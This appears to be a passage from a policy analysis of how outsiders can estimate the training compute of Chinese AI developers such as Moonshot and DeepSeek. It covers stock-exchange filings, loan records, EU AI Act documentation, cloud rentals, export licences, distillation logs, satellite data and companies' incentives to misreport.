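A technical report usually appears with the model or within weeks, and outsiders can check part of it. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launch, so anyone can confirm the number of active parameters by counting the parameters and checking how many experts the model uses for each token. But no established method can determine from the finished model how many tokens Moonshot trained it on or how many attempts it made during RL. If Moonshot reported 30 trillion training tokens when the true number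 was 50 trillion, outsiders would underestimate K3's pretraining compute by 40% and couldn't prove the error.

Tests on the models fill in some of what the reports leave out. Will DePue's hardware traces, the comparisons of writing style and the speed measurements at different hosts required no one's permission. But developers can defeat such tests once they know about them. For example, a developer could create a model's starting values on an old Hopper chip and then train on Blackwell chips. A test is therefore most reliable on models released before it became public.

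This channel also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba had shown signs of moving towards closed releases. In August an article on the Chinese site Huxiu warned that developers who seek European customers could face Chinese limits on sending frontier weights abroad.

### Hong Kong filings and loan records

Stock exchange filings are the best source of spending data. Zhipu's figures for research compute were about six months old when it listed, and MiniMax's were about three. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies combined.

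Companies can be sued or penalized for false statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than those from an interview. Companies still have some freedom to decide what counts as research, and Zhipu's total left out its own hardware. The filings also give amounts of money rather than numbers of chips, so estimates of compute vary by a factor of two across the range of rental prices that Denain and Wu used.

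Filings don't cover the companies needed for some of the most important comparisons. Rhodium Group based its study of AI finance on 13 listed firms, which did not include ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the study left out the developer with the most compute and the one with the best results. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong early in 2027, which may provide some of the missing data. A prospectus like Zhipu's would show what Moonshot spent on research compute while developing K3, though Moonshot might disclose little about where that compute came from, given the accusations about restricted chips.

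Lenders also keep records. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes loan papers that Bloomberg obtained. According to these papers, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers in Qingyang, in western China, for $64.8 million. Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350% above the American rate. The servers' owner, which its website describes as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It used the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

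Moonshot says the papers are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. If the papers are right, they support the view that Moonshot had money but could not easily get chips. At eight chips per server, however, the deal covers 256 chips, under 1% of the compute that Pilz and Khan project for DeepSeek. Loan records can show the price of a deal within three months, but they don't give a developer's total.

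### Training compute under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much compute they used for training and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The public doesn't see it, because the Act protects trade secrets.

Open-weight developers are exempt from this duty unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. They must then also notify the European Commission within two weeks. Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe have the same duties, since the law also covers providers from outside the EU, as Yicai explains.

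The low end of K3's estimated training compute is almost exactly at the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an even closer case. Its pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and RL at a tenth of that amount would bring the total to 1.07 × 10^25, just over it. Whether DeepSeek has to document V4 Pro's compute may therefore depend on an RL figure that only DeepSeek knows, and a developer in this position has a reason to undercount.

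The AI Office has only a limited ability to check such counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents and evaluate models. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the EU's enforcement.

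The Commission's leverage over Chinese start-ups is also modest. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and it can restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting access does little once users have downloaded the weights. Chinese developers do not seem eager to deal with the EU either. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, but Huxiu found no Chinese model developer among them.

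Two parts of the Act could still help outsiders. It tells the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. If a developer publishes no token count for a listed model, the listing would suggest that the lowest estimates of its training compute are wrong, although the Commission can also list models for reasons other than compute. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also apply to models that companies use internally and never release. If so, the AI Office could learn about unreleased American models, which would show whether the gap between released models is misleading.

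### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies could report how much compute Chinese developers lose under the November rule, which is one of the most important open questions. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount these developers rent at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

The upper end of this range is the compute that someone could have rented, while the lower end is based on the rentals that journalists and other public sources have revealed. To estimate the upper end, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American chips sold from 2022 to 2025, then removed sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduced the estimate to about 9 million.

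King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end, if the press reports are accurate. Each report adds little to the total. For example, Tencent's $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200 chips in Japan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) amounts to about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of King's lower figure. The reports also omit any deals that journalists didn't discover.

Nobody publishes a total for the compute that Chinese companies rent from cloud companies. Renting was legal without a licence, so there are no licence applications to count. Cloud companies have no commercial reason to reveal their customers, and King knows of none that shares this figure even with the US government. A Chinese company can also rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, in which case the cloud company may not know who uses the chips. When BIS announced its rule in November 2026, its statement included no estimate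 of how much compute the rule would affect.

Estimates of the rented share therefore vary widely, and so do predictions of the rule's effect. The last column below uses the invented slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Estimate | Rented share of Chinese compute | Points lost if all of it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 23% | 1.1 |
| King, rentals add 60% to China's own compute | 38% | 2.0 |
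| ChinaTalk, rentals add 80% | 44% | 2.6 |
| King's upper end of 9 million | 89% | 9.6 |

The last row assumes that King's 60% refers to the lower figure, which implies that Chinese companies own about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The predicted loss more than doubles between the lowest estimate and ChinaTalk's, even without that extreme case. An analyst who assumed 23% when the true figure was 44% would expect too small a setback, and might attribute the rest to lost distillation.

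Cloud companies already have the records that would settle this. They log the type of chip, chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing, and Ansari rates the use of such records as possible today. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Each company has records only for its own customers, so someone would have to combine the figures.

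The United States planned to collect some of this information through an executive order of October 2023, which told cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule applies to clusters of about 760 H100s or more, so licence applications should cover much smaller clusters. Existing data centers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and their applications could give BIS its first systematic list of Chinese tenants. But an operator that drops its Chinese customers need not apply, so it would leave no record of how much it had supplied to them.

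Until then, outsiders depend on leaks and commercial trackers. In the week of the rule's release, two people told The Information that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Both kinds of information arrived quickly, but leaks tend to be about famous companies, and cancelling a contract does not necessarily take a chip out of use.

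BIS could publish a quarterly total for all companies headquartered in China without naming any customer or data center. The total would be enough to choose between the rows of the table, but not to compare developers.

### Export licences

Licences show what Chinese companies want to buy and at what price, which helps to distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, at about $27,000 each. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The orders come to about $54 billion, almost two-fifths of what Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in all of 2026.

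The orders are weaker evidence against the capital explanation than they appear, because buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, and an order commits them to little until they pay. Deposits, deliveries and cancellations would be much better evidence. Nvidia has these figures, and BIS can demand them from licence applicants. IFP recommends that BIS ask for private order and price data, though for a different purpose, which is to check whether sales to China delay American customers.

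US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but congressional committees can request them. A committee could publish the total number of H200s delivered to Chinese AI developers. The test of H200 deliveries described earlier requires the number for each developer, and companies would resist the release of those figures much more strongly than the release of a total.

### American logs of suspected distillation

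American developers' logs record how many answers each suspected account collected, when, and on what subjects, but not what a Chinese company did with the answers. Chris McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that all three leading American developers accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, but outsiders have seen totals rather than the logs.

The companies choose what to release, and a high count supports their case for restrictions. They could inflate the count by including a reseller's ordinary customers. But a company that wants to show that its safeguards work has a reason to report a sharp fall in it.

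An independent body such as CAISI or UK AISI could inspect the logs, check a sample of the attributions, run the comparison between Fable's collected answers and K3's weights, and publish only the result. For the predictions about 2027, the most useful series would be the number of exchanges per Chinese developer per month from mid-2026, counted the same way throughout. Otherwise, a better detector would make distillation appear to grow just as the safeguards were reducing it.

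### The claim about chips in Thailand

Governments may have information that no company will publish, but outsiders usually see only a sentence or two of it. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House*).

That sentence includes the word "likely" and doesn't name K3, so it is more cautious than many later versions. Nine days later, McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House had said Moonshot reached K3's level by training it on banned chips in Thailand. His statement repeats the same claim in a stronger form, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.

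DePue's traces and The Information's sources also indicate that Moonshot used Blackwell chips for K3, but neither shows that the chips were in Thailand. The location matters because renting chips in Thailand was legal at the time (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*), whereas shipping them to China without a licence was not.

For the capability gap, the number of chips matters more than their location. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, adjusted for the newer chip's higher peak, pretraining K3 would have taken two to six weeks on 10,000 GB300s and five to 15 months on 1,000. In the nearly six months between K2.5 in January and K3 in July, 1,000 chips could have done all of the pretraining at the low estimate but less than half of it at the high one. Kratsios's quoted sentence is compatible with either number of chips.

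The government may not have complete information either. Stanciuc reports that the White House did not coordinate the post with the Commerce Department, and that the department's enforcement team began listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips only a few days later. A useful release would give a range for the number of chips and the months of use. It could do this without revealing how the government got the information.

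### Satellites, power and indirect estimates

Large data centers are hard to hide. Satellite images show construction, infrared images show heat, and electricity use roughly indicates how many chips are running. If DeepSeek got as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI does on average, its projected 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents would need 85 to 100 megawatts, enough to stand out if the chips were all at one site.

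An image doesn't show who rents the building. The 32 servers in Qingyang would need less than one megawatt. Huawei's chips also deliver less computing power per megawatt than Nvidia's, so an analyst can convert a power reading into compute only by knowing which chips are inside. Ansari writes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

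Indictments and press investigations are slower but more specific. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, and estimates a true total of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. If the median is right, investigators have found evidence of less than half of the smuggled chips. The cases rarely show which developer ended up with them.

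Estimates of China's total compute can be checked by comparing independent methods. One article in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips China gets through every supply route. A companion article estimates the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and its figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is nearly the same as the first. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but the second writer admits to a good deal of guesswork and says that both estimates could be wrong. Even a reliable national total would not explain why Moonshot does better than ByteDance.

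Chips that count their own operations would provide far more precise data. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed for debugging rather than to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread, which would be too late to help explain the gap in 2027.

### Why companies may misreport

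A developer that reports a small training run looks efficient, which attracts customers and researchers and draws less attention to where its chips came from. The standard example is DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, which covered one training run but which readers repeated as the cost of the whole model. Epoch AI warns that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

American companies have similar motives. Anthropic's December disclosure about Claude supported the company's argument for a lower regulatory threshold and made its researchers look good. That doesn't make the disclosure false, but a statement that benefits its author in two ways needs more checking than one that goes against the author's interests.

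Reports of a chip shortage are weak evidence of one because almost everyone can use them. A Chinese developer can use them to ask Beijing for chips or to excuse a late model. An American supporter of export controls can cite the same reports as proof that the controls work, and an opponent can cite them as proof that the controls are pushing China to build its own industry. As an invented example, suppose an executive has a 90% chance of complaining about chips if the company is short of them and a 70% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a complaint raises belief in a shortage from 50% to only 56%.

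An admission is stronger evidence when it hurts the speaker. According to Epoch AI's essay, Tang Jie of Zhipu said in early 2026 that the gap with American AI might be widening. A newly listed company gains little from telling investors that it may be falling behind, although the remark could also be an appeal for support. Spending is harder to fake than talk, so if Moonshot paid several times the American rate for servers in Qingyang, that contract is better evidence of a chip shortage than interviews are.
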